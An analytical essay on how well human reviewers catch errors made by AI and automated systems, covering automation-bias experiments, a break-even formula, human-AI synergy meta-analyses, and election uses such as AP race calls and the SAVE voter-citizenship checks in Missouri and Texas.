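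Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to perceived competence. They calculate that teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73 per cent of the additional error under the algorithm label. This explanation is doubtful, because the teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's, even when the suggested grade was harsh. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so the ratings may partly reflect their grading decisions. It remains unclear why teachers left harsh grades standing more often when they came from an algorithm.

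The dispute matters little to an institution that already uses software and wants to know whether its reviewers will catch the mistakes, but it matters more to one choosing between software and a human assistant. Suppose a county replaced a junior employee who compiled lists of doubtful registrations with software that made just as many mistakes. If the teachers' results carried over, the clerk who checked the lists would catch only slightly fewer mistakes than before.

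Other differences between people and software might still matter. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which mistakes were more systematic when people reviewed a machine's labels than when they did the labelling themselves, which fits the argument from correlated error. Software is also easier to change. The post *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* notes that its authors cannot regulate the advice physicians give one another but can try to design better systems. In their own experiment, physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice.

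### What raises or lowers the catch rate

Reviewers do worse when an output is harder to verify, as the online workers did when they had to apply a rule to spot a mistake. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports more generally that people defer more to outputs that are harder to confirm independently. This is a problem because institutions most need competent reviewers for the mistakes that are hard to see.

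Having to enter a correct value made the workers less willing to reject a figure but no worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. Whether an institution should worry about this depends on how often its system is wrong and which kind of mistake does more harm. In a benefits office where a missed mistake costs somebody their income, fewer corrections could do serious harm even if total accuracy stayed the same. Beck and colleagues note that their task was short and that the extra effort might feel more burdensome after hours of work.

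Reviewers' attitudes matter in a similar way. Before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered questions about their views of AI. Those with more negative views rejected more figures, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. This does not show that institutions should hire sceptics, because four of the seven figures were wrong, which is an unusually favourable setting for a sceptic.

Suppose a sceptic's catch rate and false-override rate are both five percentage points higher than an enthusiast's. If 400 of 700 figures are wrong, the sceptic catches 20 more mistakes and wrongly overrides 15 more correct figures, a net gain of five. If only seven of the 700 are wrong, the sceptic catches, on average, less than one extra mistake and wrongly overrides about 35 more correct figures. The researchers also could not assign the workers' attitudes at random, so some other trait of sceptical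 people might explain their better results.

Evidence that experience helps reviewers catch mistakes is mixed. Very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior and non-specialist staff more often agree with wrong outputs. But experience did not affect the results in the trial with heart sounds, though with 48 participants the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. Among the Greek teachers, the extra deference to a harsh algorithm appeared in those under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who considered themselves good with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the estimates for some groups overlap, but the comparisons don't support the idea that familiarity with technology makes someone a better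 reviewer.

These results are compatible if the effect of experience depends on its kind. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms can draw on that experience to reject a suggestion. Confidence with computers does not help a reviewer do this, and may only make the suggestion seem more credible. The physicians who judged the heart sounds had some relevant skill, but many had little practice, and on average they rated their ability to interpret heart sounds at 3 out of 5.

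None of the recent trials randomly varied reviewers' workload, although workload is central to Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation. Participants could replay each heart sound as often as they liked. Beck and colleagues found that workers who took longer were more accurate after controlling for other characteristics, but without those controls, time and accuracy were almost unrelated. They also cite research in which people followed an AI's suggestion more closely when they had less time. Reviewers in busy offices may therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes than these trials suggest, but the trials cannot show how much smaller.

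The bonus did not improve the online workers' accuracy. This may be because it was only £0.75 and nine in ten of them could not win it. Or they may already have been doing their best, and money would not help anyone apply a reporting rule they did not understand.

### From experiments to other fields

These results may not apply to real work, mainly because many studies of automation bias used people who knew little about the task and had nothing to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which covers research on systems that explain their outputs, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks that suited their expertise. Three of the nine also met those conditions, but their evidence of bias was much weaker. Several of the others paid online workers to make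 judgements such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that much of the bias in such studies arose because participants lacked an incentive to check the AI properly.

That explanation does not work for every experiment. The radiologists and the physicians in Pakistan were doing a version of their daily work, yet wrong advice strongly affected both groups. Expertise did not protect them as the survey would suggest. But nobody's health was at risk in either experiment, and a radiologist might look longer at an image if a mistake could harm a patient.

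Evidence from real treatment suggests that clinicians catch many mistakes but far from all. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent of cases patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. The catch rate of about 75 per cent is better than the radiologists achieved in the 2023 experiment, and better than in older mammography research cited by *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), in which experienced physicians failed to overrule 33 to 48 per cent of wrong advice. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since catch rates for different kinds of image are not directly comparable.

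Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI. The older electrocardiogram research cited by *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* found the same two effects. A tool can therefore help on balance even when reviewers catch few of its mistakes, if it is right often enough.

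Most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. In a live consultation, a physician can gather new evidence against a wrong suggestion by asking another question or ordering another test. But suggestions that arrive while the physician is still gathering information may influence which questions the physician asks. An experiment that gives every participant the same complete file cannot detect either effect.

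Outside medicine, there is plenty of evidence that automation bias does harm, but less about how often. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes consequences ranging from false legal accusations to deaths, and identifies the bias as a particular danger in national security and military operations. Such cases show that reviewers sometimes fail badly, but not how often they catch the system's mistakes, because nobody counts the times a reviewer corrected it.

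An institution in another field can estimate its own catch rate only by testing its own reviewers, but it can compare its circumstances with those in the experiments. Planted mistakes affected between 30 and 57 per cent of the scored outputs in the experiments with mammograms and company reports, whereas a system in use may be wrong once in several hundred cases. The experiments were also short. The online workers spent about nine minutes checking their ten figures, and the physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes, whereas real reviewers may do the same work for months. Both differences probably make real reviewers less watchful than the participants were. But real reviewers have consequences to think about, and some have evidence that the system lacks.

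A county clerk with a voter's original registration form is better placed to catch a mistake than a physician with only an ambiguous heart sound. But having the evidence is not enough. The Greek teachers could work out the right grade by counting the answers marked correct on the page, yet on average they corrected only about half of the harsh grade's error.

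## When adding a reviewer improves accuracy

As Emanuel's argument implied, a reviewer improves accuracy only by removing more mistakes than they add. The same reviewer can therefore improve accuracy with one system but not with another.

### The break-even condition

Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *w* the false-override rate. The system is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer leaves a share 1 − *w* of those alone. It is wrong in the remaining 1 − *a*, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of those. Accuracy after review is therefore

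*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

This exceeds *a* only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*.

The table applies this to a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the system's mistakes, which is within the range found in the experiments on automation bias.

| System accuracy (*a*) | False-override rate (*w*) | Accuracy after review | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.895 | Slightly worse |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.922 | Better |
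| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.974 | Worse |

The last two rows describe the same reviewer working with different systems. In 1,000 cases, the 90 per cent system makes 100 mistakes. The reviewer corrects 40 of them but introduces 18 new ones by changing correct outputs. The 99 per cent system makes ten mistakes, and the reviewer corrects four of them but introduces about 20 new ones.

Dividing both sides of the condition by (1 − *a*)*w* gives *c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*). The left side is how many times as likely the reviewer is to change a wrong output as a right one, and the right side is the system's odds of being right. A reviewer who changes 40 per cent of wrong outputs and 2 per cent of right ones has a ratio of 20. That is enough for a system with odds of 9 to 1, but not for one with odds of 99 to 1. This reviewer would raise the accuracy of any system that is less than about 95 per cent accurate and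 lower it for any system above that level.

Catching an AI error improves accuracy only if the reviewer then reaches the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong output is enough. But a physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

Some models leave out false overrides. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) assumes that the final output is wrong only if the AI makes a mistake and the reviewer misses it, which amounts to setting *w* to zero. In this model, review can never lower accuracy, but if reviewers' pay depends only on the accuracy of the results, the cost of keeping them attentive grows without limit as the AI improves.

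Suppose a proper check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 and finds 40 per cent of mistakes, and the reviewer earns a bonus for every correct result. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, checking raises the chance of the bonus by 4 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $25 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in 1,000, the bonus must be at least $2,500. Naito adds that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of mistakes when the AI is 90 per cent accurate may therefore catch a smaller share when it is 99 per cent accurate.

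### When one mistake costs more than another

If a missed error costs *k* times as much as a false override, review pays when

*k*(1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*.

In the last row of the table, review reduces total harm once *k* exceeds about five. If *k* is 100, the unreviewed system's ten mistakes in 1,000 cases cause 1,000 units of harm. With the reviewer, six mistakes get through and about 20 false overrides add one unit each, for a total of about 620. The reviewer therefore cuts the harm by more than a third, even though accuracy falls from 99 to 97.4 per cent.

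Anyone can make review look worthwhile by choosing a large enough *k*, so the ratio needs a justification. Medical statisticians derive it from the choices people would make. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent. At that threshold the odds of cancer are one to four, so he must regard a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

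With a ratio of 100, the same reasoning implies that a reviewer should override any output with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. An average output of the 99 per cent system is at that threshold, and overriding all 1,000 outputs would produce a loss of 990 units, slightly less than overriding none. If an institution finds this result absurd, it has set the ratio too high for its own case.

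Adding a reviewer is easier to justify if an override only delays the decision. Holding back a correct output causes a wait and a second check, after which the output can still take effect, whereas reversing it puts a wrong decision in its place, which may do as much harm as a mistake by the machine. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* applies this idea to a model that classifies breast cell samples. Sending a sample to an expert, or for a tissue test, when the estimated cancer risk is at least 5 per cent treats a missed cancer as about 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary referral.

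Review can also improve accuracy when the reviewer can delay doubtful results instead of overruling them. Suppose the reviewer of the 99 per cent system handles 1,000 samples and doubts four of the ten wrong results and 20 of the correct ones. If the reviewer's answer replaces the system's, the number of mistakes rises from ten to about 26. If the reviewer can only refer the 24 doubtful samples to an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time, the number falls to about seven. Referral delays 24 results and takes up the expert's time, and its advantage disappears where waiting does serious harm.

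### Two meta-analyses

Few experiments report catch rates and false-override rates, but many report how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. The JAMA essay relied on this meta-analysis.

The meta-analysis used Hedges' *g* to compare tasks with different scoring. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If individual scores on a test typically vary by 10 points around the average, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. Each such comparison is one effect size, and the 106 experiments produced 370.

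On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (augmentation, *g* = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23), so there was no synergy.

That second average mixes two situations with opposite results. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54), but better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46). Removing the reviewers would on average have improved results in the first situation and worsened them in the second, so an institution considering it needs to know which situation it is in.

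Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They point to an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The break-even formula implies that participants in the bird task, who raised accuracy from 73 to 90 per cent, corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes. Participants judging hotel reviews must have changed at least 5 per cent of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. These minimums assume that the bird group changed no correct answers and the hotel group corrected no mistakes, so the actual rates could be higher.

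Results also varied by type of task. When people chose between fixed options with AI, they did worse than the better of human or AI alone (*g* = −0.27). Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but with only 34 effect sizes this was not distinguishable from zero. Human review of a flag, a diagnosis or a safety finding is closer to choosing between fixed options. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output had no significant effect.

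Most of those experiments used older AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, such as language models (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents search for papers, judge whether they qualify and extract the numbers, and the analysis updates itself as new studies appear. The October version has 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis.

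| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, *g* (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy, *g* (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Variation in synergy not due to sampling error (*I*²) | 97.7% | 93.8% |

The two confidence intervals for synergy overlap considerably, so the results do not show that combinations have become worse. The pattern held even though the technology and almost all of the studies had changed.

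The 2026 figure for synergy is based on only the 54 experiments that also measured the AI alone, and those may differ from the rest. Eight of them were outliers, and excluding these shrinks the loss to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. The augmentation figure may be too high because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers do not publish disappointing results.

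The automated method may also introduce errors. When an AI from a different developer rechecked 30 papers at each stage, it agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. Vaccaro and colleagues note, however, that different models may make similar errors. They also checked samples themselves, but describe this as a sanity check.

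An *I*² above 90 per cent means that nearly all the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average poorly predicts the result at any particular hospital or election office. Some of the differences in the 2026 data follow a pattern, with greater synergy where people and AI handled separate parts of a task. People also gained more from AI when it explained its output, unlike in the 2024 data. But the researchers tested many such factors one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and studies that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

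A more basic objection is that participants had little chance to become good reviewers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. Synergy tended to be positive in those conditions (*g* = 0.12) and negative in those without feedback (−0.17), although neither figure was clearly different from zero.

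The contrast was sharper in studies where the AI explained its outputs, with a *g* of 0.30 when people received feedback and −0.31 when they did not. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Feedback is also impossible where nobody learns the right answer, such as whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan.

### Where people are right and the AI is wrong

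A person and an AI can be more accurate together than either is alone only if they make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often people and AI make different mistakes on 3,957 questions that both often get wrong, such as whether a robot's plan is dangerous or whether a chatbot is lying. They recruited 416 raters online. Three raters answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

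Without help, these committees were right on 62.5 per cent of the questions, and Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, on 65.3 per cent. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of all questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5 per cent. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0 per cent. Human and AI errors were also less correlated than those of Sonnet and Google's Gemini, so people had more to add to a model than a second model did. This supports the argument from correlated error for keeping people involved.

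The 12.7 per cent is not typical of systems in use, because the researchers deliberately left out tests on which AI scored 70 per cent or more. If a system is 99 per cent accurate, people can be right and the system wrong in at most 1 per cent of cases.

Shi and colleagues then looked at raters who had help from an AI. In one arrangement, Sonnet supplied three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. On questions that Sonnet alone got wrong, the committees' accuracy was 20.6 per cent with this help and 36.7 per cent without it. On questions Sonnet got right, their accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with it. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy was 61.7 per cent.

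In the other arrangement, Gemini broke each question into parts and filled in most of the answers for the rater to check. Overall accuracy was 64.5 per cent, two points higher than without help. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone, accuracy was 21.8 per cent, compared with 36.2 per cent without help. An institution that tracked only overall accuracy would have counted this as a success, even though its reviewers had become less able to correct the AI.

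The break-even condition explains why neither version of Sonnet's partnership was more accurate than Sonnet alone. If the committee's answer is final, the catch rate is its accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong, and the false-override rate is its error rate on the questions Sonnet got right. For a system that is right 65.3 per cent of the time, the catch rate must be at least 1.9 times the false-override rate. It was about 1.5 times without help and 1.3 times with it.

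The loss also occurred on serious questions. Raters without help recognised 89.7 per cent of the dangerous robot plans that were described in detail. With help they recognised 81.2 or 84.9 per cent, depending on the method, though they got better at recognising safe plans. This is a bad trade-off if missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm.

These comparisons do not prove that the help caused the difference. The researchers collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies and did not assign raters at random. The raters were also not specialists, and the answers Sonnet gave alone sometimes differed from the ones the raters saw. But an earlier study with a different model, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a similar imbalance. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4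 points on questions the AI got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong.

An institution could keep the AI from influencing reviewers by collecting human and AI answers separately and then choosing between them. Both teams tried this, choosing whichever source seemed more reliable for each question, mostly based on stated confidence. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points over the AI alone, too little for their study to distinguish from chance. Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations and, even with the best-performing rule for each, scored on average 0.3 points below the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

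Routing failed because neither side's confidence predicted correctness well enough. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, Sonnet was more confident in the correct one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Agreement among the human raters scored 64 per cent on the same measure. On the earlier study's questions about deception, the AI's confidence predicted correctness no better than chance, so a router could not identify the cases where people could have helped.

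When an AI's confidence is a good indicator of whether it is right, dividing cases between the AI and people can work. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which the best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and left the uncertain ones to people, who also saw the AI's prediction. Almost all of the benefit came from dividing the cases, and showing people the prediction added very little.

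Combining answers by a fixed rule has also improved accuracy. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 2,133 written medical cases that physicians had already diagnosed. The physicians and models each ranked their suggested diagnoses. A formula added up the scores for each diagnosis, giving more weight to higher-ranked suggestions and to more accurate physicians and models. Mixed groups of physicians and models outperformed individual physicians, individual models and groups of only one kind.

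The physicians had not seen the models' answers, so the formula could draw on their independent knowledge. When a model did not list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it in 30 to 38 per cent of cases. Diagnosis has so many possible answers that two sources seldom agree on the same wrong one, which probably made agreement more informative than it would be on a yes-or-no question. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and better ones leave fewer mistakes for physicians to correct. This arrangement also offers little to those who want a person to be answerable for the result, because people contribute evidence but nobody reviews the outcome.

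*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a theoretical model to explain the difference between these successes and the failures. In the model, a person who perfectly combined their own information with the AI's would always add something, however capable the AI became. But people tend to count evidence again when the AI has already used it, as the Danish physicians did with the dipstick. Because of this error, the model predicts that an AI above a certain level of ability does better alone. The AI reaches that level as soon as it is more capable than the person if they have nearly the same information, but it needs a larger lead if they share less.

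### Responsibility and rare disasters

Advocates of full automation have a stronger case on accuracy when the machine outperforms the people who would review it and those people have no additional information, and a weaker one when people are the better judges or have evidence of their own. Critics who call review a formality are making a different point, since a reviewer who approves every output leaves accuracy unchanged.

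None of this affects the argument that a person harmed by a decision is owed someone answerable for it. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out that synergy is only a relative measure. A poor reviewer and a poor system can achieve it by being slightly less bad together than either is alone, and a pair can achieve it while undermining accountability or demanding exhausting vigilance from the reviewer.

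Averages can also hide unfairness. Suppose review raises accuracy from 90 to 93 per cent for nine-tenths of applicants and lowers it from 90 to 80 per cent for the remaining tenth, who belong to a minority. Overall accuracy rises to 91.7 per cent, but the minority's error rate doubles. The higher average would not justify that result, whether it came from human review or from a machine alone.

An overall catch rate can also mislead when a few rare errors do far more harm than the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it may be right to keep people involved even when AI is more accurate on average, if they reduce the number of these errors. The relevant catch rate is then the one for those errors. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, of which 99 do one unit of harm each and one does 1,000. Two reviewers each wrongly override about 200 correct decisions, also doing one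 unit of harm each time. The first catches 40 of the minor mistakes but always misses the serious one, which leaves the institution about 160 units worse off. The second misses every minor mistake but has a 40 per cent chance of catching the serious one, for an expected net gain of about 200 units. Yet the first reviewer's overall catch rate is 40 per cent, compared with an expected 0.4 per cent for the second.

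People tend to miss what they rarely see, so defenders of human review cannot assume that they have the second kind of reviewer. A better system also does not necessarily mean fewer disasters. In an example from Naito, an agency's screening improves until it makes half as many errors per application, but AI helps applicants submit three times as many applications, so the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

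Experiments are usually too small to resolve the disagreement about disasters. If a system makes a catastrophic error once in 100,000 decisions, a test with 3,957 randomly chosen cases has about a 4 per cent chance of including one. The test would give a good estimate of average accuracy, but almost no information about whether the machine or its reviewer can be trusted with the worst case.

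## Human checks on automated analysis in elections

People who work on elections can often check a result against evidence that the software did not produce, as Lennon could with the registration forms. Much of the software is also simpler than the AI in the medical experiments. Of the four tasks below, only signature verification commonly uses machine learning.

| Task | What the software does | Kind of software | What people do |
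|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a race | Estimates whether a trailing candidate can still win | Statistical modelling | Decide whether to declare a winner |
| Checking voter rolls | Looks up voters' citizenship in federal records | Database matching | Look for other proof and decide on the registration |
| Verifying signatures on mail ballots | Scores how alike two signatures are | Image recognition, often with machine learning | Judge the signatures that score low |
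| Auditing a vote count | Counts the marks on ballots | Fixed counting rules | Read a random sample of the paper ballots |

### Calling a race

No national agency in the United States announces winners on election night, so news organisations work them out from partial counts. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, declares winners in about 5,000 contested races at a general election. Other outlets rely on its calls, so a mistake by AP would appear in many places at once. NPR relied on AP's calls in November 2026, according to Pratz's *How NPR makes race calls in the 2026 election* (2026).

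AP's *How we declare winners*, a page updated days before the 2026 midterms, explains that AP calls a race only when the trailing candidates can no longer win. AP does not name "likely" winners, and it ignores other organisations' calls. If a candidate concedes early, AP reports the concession but does not treat it as a result.

If a candidate leads by 40,000 votes and 100,000 ballots remain, the opponent needs more than 70 per cent of them to win. Whether that is plausible depends on where the ballots come from. In Nieman Reports' *How the AP Calls Elections*, Sally Buzbee, AP's former executive editor, gives the example of Wisconsin in 2016. A large batch of votes arrived from Milwaukee, which favoured Hillary Clinton, but her margin there was too small to overcome Donald Trump's lead in the state. AP then called Wisconsin, and with it the presidency, for Trump.

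AP's software combines the vote count with past results, voter registration, early voting, estimates of the ballots still to come and a large survey of voters called AP VoteCast. A race caller follows the numbers for a state and proposes a call, and a decision editor approves it or asks the caller to wait. Buzbee describes an editor who is nervous about a slow-reporting county and wants to see another 20 per cent of the vote. In very close and important races, the executive editor also had to understand the data and sign off.

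AP has a stricter rule for the most important close contests at the top of the ballot, which requires every member of the decision team to agree. David Scott, who oversaw AP's elections operation, explained the rule to Meir (2024) before the 2024 election, in *How does AP call races?*. Any analyst who notices a problem can therefore stop a call. But the analysts work from the same count and the same survey, so unanimity offers little protection against an error in data they all trust. The rule also makes calls slower, but this is a minor drawback because officials will certify the result anyway.

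Calls in lopsided races come closest to being automated. AP can call some of these races as the polls close, but only if VoteCast confirms the result that analysts expected from past voting and other data, according to OPB's *The AP has called winners in elections for more than 170 years* (2024). Buzbee adds that a program may also sample the first returns and check for counties or precincts that differ from expectations. An editor still approves the call, though an easy race may need only a quick look at the data.

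In 2020 AP was right in 99.9 per cent of its calls and made no mistakes in declaring state winners for president and Congress. At that rate, 5,000 calls would include about five wrong ones. These results reflect people and software working together, so they do not show how many wrong calls the editors stopped or how many correct ones they delayed.

Florida in 2000 is the best-known failure. AP and the major television networks called the state for Al Gore, relying largely on election-day polling, and withdrew the call as the votes came in. The networks then declared George W. Bush the winner and had to withdraw that call as well. AP considered the race too close and made no second call. "Sometimes the hardest thing to do is to not make a call," the AP editor Stephen Ohlemacher remarked in Arizona Daily Star's *Why does The Associated Press call US elections?*

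The networks had people reviewing their calls too. CBS's inquiry later attributed the second mistake partly to a faulty count from Volusia County, which wrongly subtracted thousands of votes from Gore's total, and partly to a low estimate of the ballots still to come. AP kept its own vote count, which its analysts could compare with the pooled figures the networks used, but they had no similar check on the polling that misled everyone earlier in the evening. AP stopped using traditional exit polls after 2016, because many people no longer vote on election day and because distrust of institutions was distorting the answers people gave face to face.

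### AI in a small newsroom

AP does not cover most local contests, and small newsrooms have tried to fill the gap with AI. Local News Matters' *A Playbook for Newsrooms* describes how a San Francisco Bay Area news site tried to collect results from 13 counties. During the 2024 election, its AI tools and scrapers (programs that copy data from web pages) broke during live updates when counties changed a page's layout or the order of the candidates. Staff had to monitor the results and intervene manually.

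For the 2025 election, the staff tried to give the AI more consistent input by setting up a system that took a screenshot of each county's results page and sent it to ChatGPT to extract the numbers. In tests before the election, every tally was still zero, yet ChatGPT produced different output each time and could not reliably identify the contests. Claude had similar problems in the same system.

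The staff then had Claude write a conventional scraper, so the AI never handles the election data, and an editor checks the vote tallies before publishing them. A scraper that misreads a page will usually misread it the same way every time, so staff can find the fault by testing. If a chatbot made different mistakes at each update, the editor would have to recheck every number every half-hour. This account comes from one newsroom and includes no error rates, and newer models may well do better. The staff also warned that heavy traffic on election night could cause a scraper to fail even if it had worked when traffic was light.

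### How SAVE checks citizenship

An editor can correct a misread tally within minutes, but a citizen wrongly removed from the voter roll may not find out until election day. SAVE, the federal tool behind the flags in Boone and Travis counties, queries other federal databases rather than predicting who is a citizen, as the American Immigration Council's *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)* (2026) explains. Its results are only as current as the records in those databases.

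Before 2025, an election office could use SAVE to check only one person at a time and needed that person's immigration number. If the automated search identified the person as a noncitizen or could not confirm citizenship, the office had to request a manual search of further databases, according to the Brennan Center. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then connected SAVE to Social Security records and let states upload entire voter rolls. A DHS official said the agency had tested and released the new version in two weeks.

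The new version of SAVE first checks Social Security records. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and their records may never show the change. If the records do not show citizenship, SAVE searches other databases, but it can fail to link one person's records. The Washington Times (2026) reports that common errors involve people born abroad to American parents and children who became citizens through a parent, as Anthony Nel did. The accuracy rate that the agency gives Congress covers only the manual checks it performs after a flag, not the lists that states receive from a bulk search.

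### Missouri and Texas

Missouri first searched for about 6,000 voters whom officials had some reason to suspect. In early November 2025, the federal agency told Missouri and four other states that some of its flags were wrong. The agency supplied corrected results, and the state then sent the lists to its counties and told them to suspend the voters on them. Clerks recognised neighbours and colleagues among the names. About 70 clerks, from both parties, wrote to the speaker of the state House that there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls.

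Texas did not check the 2,724 names flagged among more than 18 million voters before sending them to its counties. A spokesperson said the secretary of state's office was not an investigative agency. Counties were supposed to investigate first and send notices like Nel's only to voters whose citizenship they could not confirm. But some clerks waited for clearer instructions, and others sent the notices right away because they did not know how to investigate. The clerk in Anderson County gave voters repeated chances to reply.

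The Texas procedure was better for voters in one respect, because a flag alone did not stop anyone from voting. But a citizen might have a reason not to reply. The Texas Tribune reported that the election administrator in Cameron County heard from a relative of a citizen who was afraid to bring documents to a county building in case federal officers were there.

County figures collected by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune vary widely:

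| County | Voters flagged | Flags found to be wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| Travis, Texas | 97 | 11 | 11% |
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% |
| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Duval, Texas | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The Missouri and Texas figures are not strictly comparable, because Missouri's count names that disappeared from the state's revised lists in January 2026, while Texas's count voters whose citizenship a document confirmed. Missouri's initial selection may also have raised its error rate, because people with an old record of being noncitizens are especially likely to have become citizens since. The Texas percentages are minimums, because some voters who never answered were probably citizens. Denton County's election administrator, who removed those voters as instructed, suspected that most of the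 people on the list were citizens.

Two different counts circulated of the flagged voters in Travis County who had proved their citizenship. The county first found that 26 of its 97 flagged voters had registered through the driver's licence agency, so it seemed that all 26 might have proved their citizenship there. State officials then searched the agency's files and found proof of citizenship for only eight of the 26, plus three flagged voters who had registered elsewhere, for a total of 11. The other 18 of the 26 are unresolved because the agency also accepts proof of lawful presence, so someone could have shown a green card there and become a citizen later.

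### What the later checks found

The Texas secretary of state did not ask the licence agency to check all 2,724 names until May 2026, about seven months after sending them to the counties. The agency finished in six weeks. Texas then told counties to reinstate voters whose proof was on file, without waiting for those voters to apply, according to The Texas Tribune.

In September the state announced that 578 of the flagged voters, or 21 per cent, had demonstrated citizenship. For 506 of them, almost nine in ten, the proof came from passport data that DHS had added to SAVE after the first search, according to a state press release quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026). Reviewers had made some of the same corrections earlier, but many counties could have avoided that work, and some voters could have avoided cancellation, if the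 state had waited for the passport records.

Contreras (2026) reported in *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting* that Texas also referred 117 people for investigation. That leaves about 2,000 flagged voters in neither group. Some may be noncitizens who registered by mistake and never voted, and others may be citizens who have not proved their citizenship. Counting them all as correct flags would understate the error rate, while counting them all as citizens would greatly overstate it.

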